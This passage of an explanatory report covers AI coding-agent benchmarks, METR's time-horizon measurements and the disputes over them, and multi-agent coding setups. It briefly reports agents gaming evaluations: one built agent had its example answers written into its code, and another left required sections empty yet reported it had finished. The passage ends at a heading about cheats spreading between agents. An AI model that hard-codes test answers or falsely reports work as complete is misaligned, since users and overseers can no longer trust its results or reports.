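Bai and colleagues think the preferred agents did better because they tested the running game, while the others mostly checked the code without displaying anything. I'm not convinced their numbers support this. The OpenAI models did spend much more of their debugging, about 80%, on full builds with tests. But live browser tests made up only 8% and 11% of their debugging, compared with 17% for Kimi K3 and 21% for GLM-5.3. With only four agents, which differed in model or harness, many other explanations are possible.

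### When the agent has to ask

All these tests give the agent a fairly complete description. ICAE-Bench gives it a vague request, and the agent has to ask for the missing details. The benchmark's projects have no visual interface to judge, but people ordering websites also leave things out of their requests.

The two best models in Peng and colleagues' experiment asked roughly 12 or 13 of the 16 questions they were allowed. They stopped with more than a quarter of the hidden requirements undiscovered, and about one in five of their questions didn't match any hidden requirement. A human customer might have volunteered some of the missing information, but the simulated user could only answer the agent's questions.

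GPT-5.5 asked better questions, uncovering 74% of the hidden requirements compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus passed slightly more of the test cases. When either model failed, its software usually ran but gave wrong answers. No model got everything right on more than 13 of the 480 projects.

On the 50 smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 37.4% of the test cases when it had to ask for worked examples, and 61.8% when the same examples were already in its folder as files. Part of the gain may arise because the examples count towards the score, though there were only one or two per feature. People ordering software from an agent may get better results by writing down a few examples of what should happen than by waiting for it to ask.

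## Measuring capability by the length of task a model can finish

Benchmark scores are hard to compare, and they don't show how big a job someone could hand to a model. METR, which helped build MirrorCode, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, which is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

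### From human hours to a curve

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score automatically. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 of them, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Here are some examples, with the time a person needs:

- **3 seconds:** pick out which of four files is a shell script
- **1 minute:** look up a simple fact on Wikipedia
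- **9 minutes:** find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation
- **56 minutes:** write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples
- **8 hours:** rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs on a graphics processor, aiming for 30 times the speed

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no usable human time for a task, it uses an estimate. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

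Agents then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how quickly success drops as tasks get longer. Because the curve depends on the logarithm of t, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

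A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours rebuilding gotree for MirrorCode, but a time horizon would count the weeks a person would need. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

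The person the model is compared with is also new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues timed people making repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

### The horizons so far

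Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested, at about 50 minutes. They also found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That was in March 2025, and the models have since left those numbers far behind:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 2 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
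| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measured) | 16 h or more | too long for the task set |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | new, longer task set |

The first four rows come from a revision that METR published in January 2026, which used 228 tasks instead of 170. On the new set, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. Some of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

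The revision also increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. People had provided usable times for only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The top end of the scale, where the newest models are, therefore depends mostly on estimates.

Opus 4.6, released a few weeks later, was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its horizon as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper half of the interval is beyond any length METR had tested.

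A few tasks could change the result substantially. In a March 2026 post, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the tasks it had made public, and the figure dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. METR had also just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

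In May, Mythos Preview reached a horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR labels its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the safest reading is that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 by an unknown amount.

### The update of November 20, 2026

METR had anticipated this problem, noting in its progress report for February (METR, 2026) that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes the addition of tasks that would take people far longer than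 the old ones and of open-ended tasks that call for judgment.

Horizons continued to grow on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year, compared with sevenfold at the January rate and a bit over threefold at the rate from 2025.

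As a rough check, the figures in the table rise from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, so a closer match to the trend would be unlikely.

The models did worse on judgment. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements don't fit together well. Most likely, the best designs came close to being useful, which would still be a big change in one year.

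In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and well-known sceptic of AI hype, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify.

The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes partly from training. AI companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, where the model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for all of METR's original tasks. The companies' own records are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, far below what a horizon of a work week would suggest.

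METR has also tried a measure that doesn't require scoring tasks as pass or fail. The "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets, the AI achieves more. METR tested this in July on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. Six models each got up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. However, the cost of human labour is very uncertain, and all six models are older than Astra.

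### What 12 hours at 50% implies at 80%

Most people wouldn't hand work to an agent that fails half the time, so it helps to know how short a task must be for the agent to succeed four times out of five.

The simplest assumption is that the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. If it completes half of all 12-hour tasks, it should complete 71% of 6-hour tasks, because a 12-hour task is two of those in a row and 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. In general, with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

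P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This equals 0.8 when t/h is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should then have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours.

METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives a little over one hour. Using 70 minutes for the arithmetic, the logistic formula needs a β of about 0.6 to pass through both points. Here are the task lengths that each model of failure gives:

| Success rate | Constant chance of failure | Logistic curve through 12 h and 70 min |
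|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 70 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 18 min |
| 95% | 53 min | 5 min |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Nobody has measured a 95% horizon of five minutes, and the figure only shows how much the estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

Opus 4.6 isn't unusual in this respect. The first estimates for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, also below 0.32.

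One reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for a model. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs on one task, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

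A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of finishing each task of that length. Rerunning an agent after it fails will help less than the 50% suggests, and a model can fail every time at a task well below its horizon.

Some of the gap may come from the curve used to fit the results, though. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can only account for those failures by becoming flatter everywhere. To show the effect, METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones.

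METR then tried other curves. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Applying both extremes to Opus 4.6 would give 7.8 hours and 2 hours 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.30, which is nearly what a constant chance of failure predicts. The two extremes don't necessarily come from the same curve, so 0.30 is an upper limit on the ratio, not an estimate. Still, quoting the 80% horizon of 70 minutes as a hard fact about the model overstates its certainty.

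### The dispute over the graph

METR's graph of horizons against release dates has become one of the most widely shared charts in AI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists citing it as evidence that human-level AI is close, pessimists citing it as evidence that a catastrophe is approaching, and chief executives changing strategy because of it. The graph does not measure how close either outcome is. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, complaining that people were "reading too much into the graph".

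#### Tidy tasks

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about real work because its tasks are so contrived. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other people or agents, and mistakes have consequences in few of them. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences and rated their longer tasks for "messiness", or features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result.

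METR accepts that models do worse on messy tasks but points to the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on either. The 30% figure is also out of date, since it covers models up to early 2025. Witkin's point about the level of the scores is stronger than his claim that the benchmark has no substance, because a graph can exaggerate how much a model would get done in an office and still track how fast models are improving.

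METR may not be able to fix this completely. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the 2025 paper, notes in a January 2026 post that companies can train models on anything a computer can grade (METR, 2026). To keep gradable tasks from overstating real-world performance, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard.

#### Who timed the tasks

Witkin also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. The 2025 paper had 558 timed attempts on tasks of a minute or longer, and only 286 succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the current tasks have no valid human completion time.

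METR's own analysis of the noise supports part of this criticism. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, which raises the horizons of the best models. Counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. A more ambitious correction suggests a reduction of about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

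The choice of which attempts to count can have the opposite effect. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that including these failures raises horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

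None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%. This agrees with METR's main defence that even large errors hardly affect the slope, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which would distort the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR has also pointed out that if the guesses for the long tasks are consistently too high or consistently too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

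#### Too few tasks, and the wrong ones

*How to game the METR plot* observes that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. Many of the tasks around this length were cybersecurity contests, and METR had published descriptions of them. A company could therefore raise its models' horizon by training them on cybersecurity contests, without making them better at anything else.

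METR agrees that the number of tasks had become too small, and added more the same month. It also keeps about 85% of them private, which prevents a model from memorising the answers but can't stop a company from training on similar problems. No evidence has emerged that any company did so to improve its models' horizon.

#### Why 50%

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement over Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers 50% success a low and arbitrary bar, because the main weakness of these systems is reliability. In his view, the model hadn't "broken" the graph, since there was still plenty of room for improvement if the bar were set at 80% or 95%.

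METR acknowledges that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, and that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. But METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, and its whole set has 228. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, either. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

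METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. But the 80% horizon partly depends on results on long tasks. The fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, so doing better on long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Marcus is right that the graph shows little about reliability, and although METR has good reasons for this, the reliability figure is still missing.

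#### Software only

Marcus adds that a 16-hour horizon in programming doesn't mean a model can do most of what people do in 16 hours. METR's measurements support this. When it applied the method to other fields, horizons for maths were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

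Even within programming, the time a task takes a person doesn't always predict how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a decent stand-in for the hours involved, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why it isn't.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' data on real work show much shorter horizons and slower growth than forecasts based on the graph. He attributes the difference to the graph's tasks having clear-cut answers, and he credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

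#### How far the scale can stretch

Every tenfold increase in the horizon covers the same distance on the graph, but Nguyen and Fithian found that these increases are not equally hard. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve, which allows for this flat stretch, predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

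They also warn that, on longer tasks, difficulty may not rise steadily with the time humans need. There could be another flat stretch between a day and a week, for example, where difficulty barely rises, and models would cross it quickly without having improved much. METR extended the scale into this range in November.

Forecasts based on task length assume that the measure still works for longer tasks. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to 167 hours by about April 2027. But most month-long projects involve other people, and none of the tasks behind the original graph did. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project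 with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the project with no feedback at all. He says nobody can tell, because METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a human.

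## How one model's output directs other models

In coding products such as Codex and Claude Code, a model can now split a job that would take one person a week among other models and write their instructions, as a manager would. Models also write prompts, programs and complete agents that continue to control other models after the model that wrote them has stopped.

### From a single prompt to a complete agent

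Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for "a birthday poster for my daughter, who loves whales". The chatbot might send an image generator this prompt: "A blue whale in a party hat leaping from a calm sea, soft watercolour, space at the top for text." OpenAI's ChatGPT has written prompts for an image model in this way since 2023. The image generator receives only the chatbot's prompt, so if the parent mentioned earlier that the printer is black and white, that fact is lost unless the chatbot includes it.

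Automatic prompt improvement adds a score to this process. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), an early paper from Google DeepMind, showed a model a list of instructions for solving school maths problems and their scores, then asked for a better one. The well-known instruction "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% correct answers. The best new instruction, which began "Take a deep breath", gave 80.2%. In newer methods such as GEPA (2025), the model reads records of failed attempts before it rewrites the prompt.

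A model can also write a program that calls another model like any other function. Say a hotel wants to know how many of its 5,000 reviews complain about noise. A strong model could write this once:

```
count = 0
for review in reviews:
    answer = ask_cheap_model("Does this review complain about noise? Answer yes or no.", review)
    if answer == "yes":
        count = count + 1
```

The cheap model now receives 5,000 prompts that no person wrote or is likely to read. If it answers "Yes." with a capital letter and a full stop, the program doesn't recognize the answer and reports zero complaints.

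*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2025) presents a model that programs new designs for agents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main agent in Claude Code can now write a script that starts other agents in stages and passes results between them.

In an orchestrator-worker setup, one model directs the others throughout the task. For the to-do list site with accounts, it might tell one worker to build the login page, another to build the list page, and a third to test both. Early systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT (both 2023) gave models fixed roles in a workflow that people had laid out in advance. In current products, the main agent decides during the run whether to start workers, how many, and what each should do.

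Finally, a model can build an agent for someone else to use. For example, a dental practice might ask a coding agent for an assistant that books appointments. The coding agent writes the assistant's instructions, the code for reading the calendar, and the rules for handing a patient over to a person. Patients then talk to a model that follows another model's instructions, and the coding agent doesn't monitor those conversations.

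### One job and twenty workers

Li and colleagues traced a run in which Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, the genetic-sequence tool from ProgramBench.

The main agent first tried out the original program. It then wrote the parts every command needs: the code for reading sequence files, the code that directs each command to the right function, and a build script. After 17.5 minutes it divided 22 of seqtk's commands among 20 workers, which all started within 11 seconds.

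Each worker's instructions listed the commands it had to write, its source files and the shared code it had to connect to. The worker also had to compare its commands' output with the original's. All the workers used the same folder, but each had its own files, and the main agent kept control of the shared code.

The main agent planned to combine and test everything at the end but never did. It waited for all 20 workers, assuming they had two hours, when the whole job had 40 minutes. Two workers finished after about five and nine minutes, but the main agent did nothing with their results. The deadline stopped the other 18, and only five of them had written any command files. The submitted program compiled, but it had no `seq` command, and it passed 92 of 440 tests.

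The plan was sensible, but it failed because of one wrong assumption about time. Even so, this was one of Kimi Code's better runs. It passed 21% of the tests, while Kimi Code's average across the study's 50 ProgramBench tasks was 1.7% with workers and 1.5% without them. The average run took about 40 minutes in both cases, so the time limit probably determined most of these results, and they show little about whether workers help.

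### When two workers conflict

Codex handles waiting better because its main agent keeps working and receives each result as it arrives. But this means the main agent and its workers can change the same files at the same time. Such clashes made up 63% of the coordination failures that Li and colleagues found in Codex runs. In one case, after the main agent had written and built a program, a worker replaced two of the program's files with a different design. The main agent noticed and had to fit the two versions together before it could deliver anything.

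Some clashes involve files that aren't part of the program. In a Claude Code run, two workers used the folder `/tmp/t1` for test files. One deleted and rebuilt the folder, and the other kept testing with the wrong files without detecting the change.

Developers usually keep agents from overwriting each other's work by giving each one its own copy of the project and merging the changes later, but the changes can then conflict during the merge. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of changes from parallel copies of the same agent, and 19.8% of them conflicted. About 42% of the conflict signals were structural, for example when one copy edited a file that another had deleted.

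Planning parallel agents' edits seems to prevent merge conflicts much better than warning the agents about overlaps. In nine scripted scenarios from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), uncoordinated edits caused 13 merge conflicts. Warnings reduced this only to 12, because they came when the edits were already under way. A planner that scheduled the edits in advance reduced it to zero.

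A merge tool can't detect every conflict, though. Suppose one worker changes a function to return prices in cents, while another writes a checkout page in a different file that expects euros. Both changes pass their own tests and merge cleanly, but the shop then charges customers a hundred times too much. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of failure, which happens because workers have out-of-date information about each other's changes.

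### What is lost between models

In most of these systems, only text and files pass between models. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a worker sees only its own part of the job, not the full task description or the other workers' conversations. The lead (their name for the orchestrator) gets only a final report from each worker.

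Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect trouble from this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent would have in front of it, and M the messages that a team makes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message made from C can leave out something useful about the answer, but it can't add anything that C didn't already contain. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the task required a package to make certain information available to other programs, but the main agent didn't mention this to the worker responsible. The worker returned the file unchanged, and no amount of thinking would have told it about the requirement.

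The proof assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything in C, and Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models don't. Models use long texts unevenly, so a short, clean message can be more useful than a full record in which the important line is hard to find. The proof also assumes that M comes only from C. A worker that runs seqtk on a strange input gets information that the orchestrator didn't have, so a coding team can exceed the limit that applies to a team answering quiz questions without tools.

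Sending more text doesn't reliably solve the problem. One script written by Claude Code collected its workers' findings into an 80,000-character briefing for the next worker. That worker still repeated much of the investigation and ran out of time. Samway and colleagues gave their agents a tool for messaging each other while they worked, and 84% of the messages from the strongest teams went to the lead. With the tool, scores didn't improve, and teams built from the weakest model lost 4 to 7 points.

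The worst losses come from work that no agent is assigned to do. In a trial with the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a worker. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's list of currently running functions, but no agent was assigned to provide it. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those tests depended on that access.

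### One agent against several

The Lua trial comes from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* by Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), who compare one agent with several at equal time and at equal cost. They randomly drew 30 tasks each from ProgramBench and NL2Repo-Bench. The same model in Codex worked either alone or with permission to start as many as 20 workers.

| Model and test | Score alone | Score with workers | Cost alone | Cost with workers |
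|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo-Bench | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The scores are the average share of hidden tests passed, not the share of programs that passed every test. Workers always helped a little, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

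These small gains are unreliable. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. If those differences follow a bell curve, the average gain over 30 tasks is uncertain by about 1.6 points, so gains of 1.2 and 1.5 points could easily be luck. More than half of the largest gain comes from one program, on which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 13% alone and 88% with workers.

The team's advantage over a single agent disappears when both spend the same amount. With GPT-5.6 Sol, after $3 of spending on a ProgramBench task, the single agent had a program that passed 68% of the tests on average, while the team had no program that ran.

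#### Why workers help on hard programs

Workers helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, partly because single agents often stopped too early. On atlas, a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at 47% alone and reached 77% with workers. When Lyu and colleagues then told the single agent to try out every part of the original program before writing any code, it reached 75%.

Across 16 hard tasks, this instruction raised the average score by 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while using workers raised it by 8.8 points and cost 275% more. But the median gain from the instruction was 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the average gain. The instruction also didn't improve the score of GPT-6.1 Sol, which already scored 88% on atlas alone. The gain from workers on the hard tasks fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

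Teams do better when both the team and the single agent have to keep working for hours. On delta, a program for displaying differences between files, a team ended 16 points above a single agent and stayed ahead at equal cost. The single agent had written all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team had written 22 files. On solar, a compiler, the team ended 20 points below the single agent. The team's main agent had added a check that rejected nearly every program with an import line, then tested the change with 27 programs that were all one line long. Two more team runs on solar also lost, mostly for other reasons.

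#### Where workers are worth the money

Samway and colleagues ran teams on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Their teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Workers were best used for planning. A team whose workers only investigated the original program, while the lead wrote and checked all the code, scored as well as one that used workers throughout, at half the cost. This fits the information argument, since these workers bring back facts that the lead didn't have.

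Cheaper models can also do the investigating. A strong lead model whose investigators ran the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna got 47.5% of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost. Workers running Luna made the result worse when they wrote the code.

The two studies differ on which tasks benefit. Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, probably because their single agents ran at a lower reasoning setting and stopped after about 20 tool calls. An agent that stops that early leaves mistakes even in a small program, which workers can then find.

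Most work for coding agents is smaller than rebuilding a program, and on these smaller tasks, using workers can lower the success rate. Li and colleagues ran 354 tasks with delegation on and off, under equal time limits. On the bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 83% of problems alone and 59% with workers. But on LoopsBench, which has the largest tasks, it solved 2 of 28 tasks alone and 6 with workers. Codex used 24 million tokens per solved task with workers and 8 million without, including tokens from failed runs. Working in parallel didn't save time on average, and runs with workers were slower in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

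Other comparisons mostly agree:

- Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations with equal computing budgets. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis that divides neatly, and up to 70% worse on planning where each step depends on the last.
- *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a team two to three times the computing power of one agent, and the two tied.
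- *TeamBench* (2026) tried 13 models and found that teams rarely beat single agents on average, partly because the models assigned to check the work accepted many failing submissions.

Using several agents may still save time. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), four agents took about 60 minutes to reach the score that a single agent reached after 120 minutes on one ProgramBench task.

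### Building a customer-service agent

When a model builds an agent for someone else, it has to find out what the customer wants and predict how another model will behave. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests this with customer service agents. In each of 53 tasks, a coding agent gets the kind of material an airline, shop, phone company or bank might give a contractor, such as handbooks, chat transcripts, spreadsheets and recordings. Some tasks also include a faulty existing agent or a simulated client who answers questions. The coding agent has up to eight hours per task.

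The benchmark then runs the finished agent with simulated customers. A conversation passes if the company's database ends up in the right state and the customer gets the right information. The finished agent also has a spending limit per conversation, so the builder can't give everything to the most expensive model.

Claude Opus 5's agents did best, passing 23.9% of conversations. The reference agents passed 82.2%, but one of the benchmark's own researchers made them with a model's help and knew the true rules, so that figure is a ceiling and not a human score.

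Opus 5's 23.9% average also depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because these models can build a mediocre agent for a simple business but fail almost completely at a complicated one. Banking accounts for 35 of the 53 tasks, and its rules break down into 2,969 facts, compared with at most 155 in any other area. Opus 5 scored 5.9% on banking and averaged 59% on the other 18 tasks, where the reference agents averaged about 87%.

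On the largest banking tasks, the builders searched about 1,700 files by keyword and opened fewer than 80 of them. Keyword search often works for code, but it can miss a rule that appears once in a chat transcript, because the rule may not contain the expected word. The builders also hardly talked to the client. One searched three times for a missing memo about a minimum deposit, gave up, and delivered the agent without it. The client would have given the figure, $2,500, if asked.

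On tasks with a client, builders that asked no questions scored 16% on average, while those that asked four or more scored 50%. Some of that difference may come from the tasks rather than the questions. ICAE-Bench also found that builders tend not to keep asking questions.

The builders varied little in how they used other models. About 92% of the finished agents used the same basic design, one model calling tools in a loop. For the phone company, a one-line hint to sort requests by purpose and review each action raised a builder's score from 31% to 67%. Codex could choose from about 20 models to run its agents, and it chose an OpenAI model 96% of the time. Most builders left much of the spending limit unused. Shi and colleagues reasonably describe this as habit more than optimisation.

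### What builders demonstrate and what they deliver

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between a good demonstration and a working product. Its benchmark has 25 tasks. Ten involve building a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Ten involve adding a feature to an existing agent, and five involve improving a working agent's score on another benchmark.

For each new agent or feature, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit versions and receive feedback on the examples. The benchmark then freezes the result and tests it on six hidden cases, and a judge model gives the agent's output a score out of 100.

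The best builder averaged 19.1 points on new agents, and the best two averaged 31.6 on added features. In 11 of the 50 attempts at a new agent, the builder finished with at least 90 points on the examples, but those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the answers to its two examples written into its code.

Some of this gap is deliberate, because the hidden cases test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. But the builder has the whole requirement, and a customer would expect all of it to work. Many failures were also much cruder than overlooking part of the requirement. Of 270 hidden runs the researchers traced, 157 failed basic validity checks, nearly all because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

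A judge model reviewed the source code of every new agent, but this didn't help identify the failures. The weakest builder, Qwen3.6, had the lowest scores for both code and results. But among the other builders' agents, those that scored zero on the hidden cases had an average code score of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest. One documentation agent left four of its five required sections empty on every hidden case and still reported that it had finished.

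Automatic tuning had the same weakness in the five improvement tasks. The builders raised scores by 13.1 points on the cases they could practise on, but by only 1.8 points on hidden cases from the same pool.

The exact scores deserve some caution because each agent was built only once in the main comparison. When Wang and colleagues repeated one commission three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. None of the builders used a Claude or GPT-6 model, so the best current models may do considerably better. In a second round with more time per case, the scores were 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases, a smaller but still large gap.

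### How one agent's cheat spreads to others

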